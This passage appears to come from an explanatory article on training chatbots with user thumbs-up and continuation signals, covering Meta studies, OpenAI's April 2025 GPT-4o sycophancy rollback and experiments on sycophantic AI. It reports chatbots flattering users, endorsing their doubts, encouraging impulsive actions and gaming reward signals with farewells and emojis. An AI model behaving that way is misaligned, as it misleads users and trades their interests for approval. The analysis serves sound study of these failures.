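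The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone. They chose the moderate version as the best balance, although its share of farewells had almost tripled. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule than adding the scores together, under which the chatbot would get credit for predicted hearts only if its answer also scored well on helpfulness.

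### Thumbs for ranking, not for direct optimisation

Nie and colleagues, also mostly at Meta, reached a more cautious conclusion from studying the company's AI characters. They trained models to predict five user signals, including thumbs-up and *continuation*, meaning that the user sends another message within ten minutes. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation mostly matched annotators' preferences between versions. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged the signals unsuitable for direct optimisation because of four faults.

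| What users do | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Ignore a clarifying question, then rate the final answer | Give a long answer instead of asking what the user meant |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common | Flatter people and wish them well |
| Rate some activities, such as romantic role-play, differently from others, such as making images | Recognise the activity instead of judging the answer |
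| Carry a good or bad mood over from earlier messages | Score the earlier conversation instead of the latest answer |

Annotators' side-by-side comparisons, like those made before the public launch, avoid the last two faults. The reward model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and training fits these scores to the annotators' choices with the logit model from the tea and coffee example. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters in that model, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as the activity or the user's mood, cancels out. Nie and colleagues use annotators' preferences as the main reward.

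They still use predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation in a step called *rejection sampling*. The software generates several answers to a prompt, ranks them using these predictions alongside other scores, and adds the best one to the training data if it is good enough. The two signals may partly correct each other, since a farewell might attract a thumbs-up but makes the user less likely to continue. Continuation is also ambiguous, because a user may write again to complain that the answer was wrong.

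Ranking limits how much harm a bad signal can do in one round. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain needless flattery, and a faulty score always ranks those answers first. Picking the best of four answers raises the share with flattery to about 4%, whereas direct optimisation could keep pushing the chatbot until nearly every answer contained it. But the harm grows with repetition. If the company trains the chatbot to match the selected answers and repeats the process, the share rises to about 15% in the second round and 47% in the third. Han and colleagues trained their chatbots with repeated best-of-four selection, and the farewells still increased.

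Nie and colleagues also watch for signs that training has gone too far. On prompts from users, a reward model preferred their twelfth version's answers to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

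Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every bias, because chatbots also imitate the earlier messages in a conversation. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the score couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

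OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests can include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. None of the release tests specifically measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please people by agreeing with or flattering them. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

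The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation is that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how these could combine. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and an agreeable one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The agreeable answer gets the higher total reward only if the thumbs signal has more than a sixth of the total weight. In this example, neither the users' preference nor the extra weight would have caused the problem alone,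 so there is no clear way to say how much of it each one caused.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change in the real update contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no results for a version without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The fact that only some users leave ratings may have contributed too, but OpenAI did not cite it as a cause, and the account contains no evidence either way.

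OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. Almost a year later, Nie and colleagues cited the episode as an example of what happens when a reward model learns from thumbs-up ratings given at the end of a chat. This is their interpretation, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention when in a conversation people gave their ratings.

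### When people approve of what doesn't help them

If every user rated every answer honestly, the log would have no selection among users. Training a chatbot on it could still make the chatbot worse for them, because people may approve of answers that don't serve their interests.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice after a quarrel with a friend. If the chatbot takes their side, 800 are satisfied and 300 later make up with the friend. If it suggests that they may be partly at fault, 600 are satisfied and 500 make up. When only a few people rate the answers, the company might see approval of 40% for the agreeable answer and 20% for the candid one. Correcting for who rates would give the true figures of 80% and 60%, but the reward model would still score the agreeable answer higher. To reach a different conclusion, the company would need data on whether the friends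 made up.

Experiments on personal conflicts support part of this account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), compared with participants who talked to a less sycophantic chatbot, those who talked to a sycophantic one rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict. This may be because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The experiments measured what participants said they intended to do, and some may have been right not to apologise.

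People can also rate help lower because it demands effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) studied 297 workers who each wrote two briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had panels that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into steps before the assistant wrote a draft. Everyone else used the same interface without the panels.

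The group with the panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. They also wrote better briefs the second time, when neither group had the panels, and there was some evidence that they remembered their topics better three days later. A company that trained or chose its product by helpfulness ratings alone would have removed the panels. The researchers didn't preregister the study, so they hadn't publicly committed to their analysis in advance. The study also compared two interfaces rather than two ways of training an assistant. People might come to value the panels after using them for longer.

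A third set of experiments gives more mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

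Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. In this study, an assistant lost approval by disagreeing more than usual but didn't gain significantly more by agreeing more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring for companies, although the baseline was already quite sycophantic.

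Despite the objective version's accuracy, another language model also found no significant difference in quality when it graded the final emails without knowing which version had helped. An assistant's honesty may matter little for a task like emailing a landlord about noisy neighbours. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, since about 50 people used each version.
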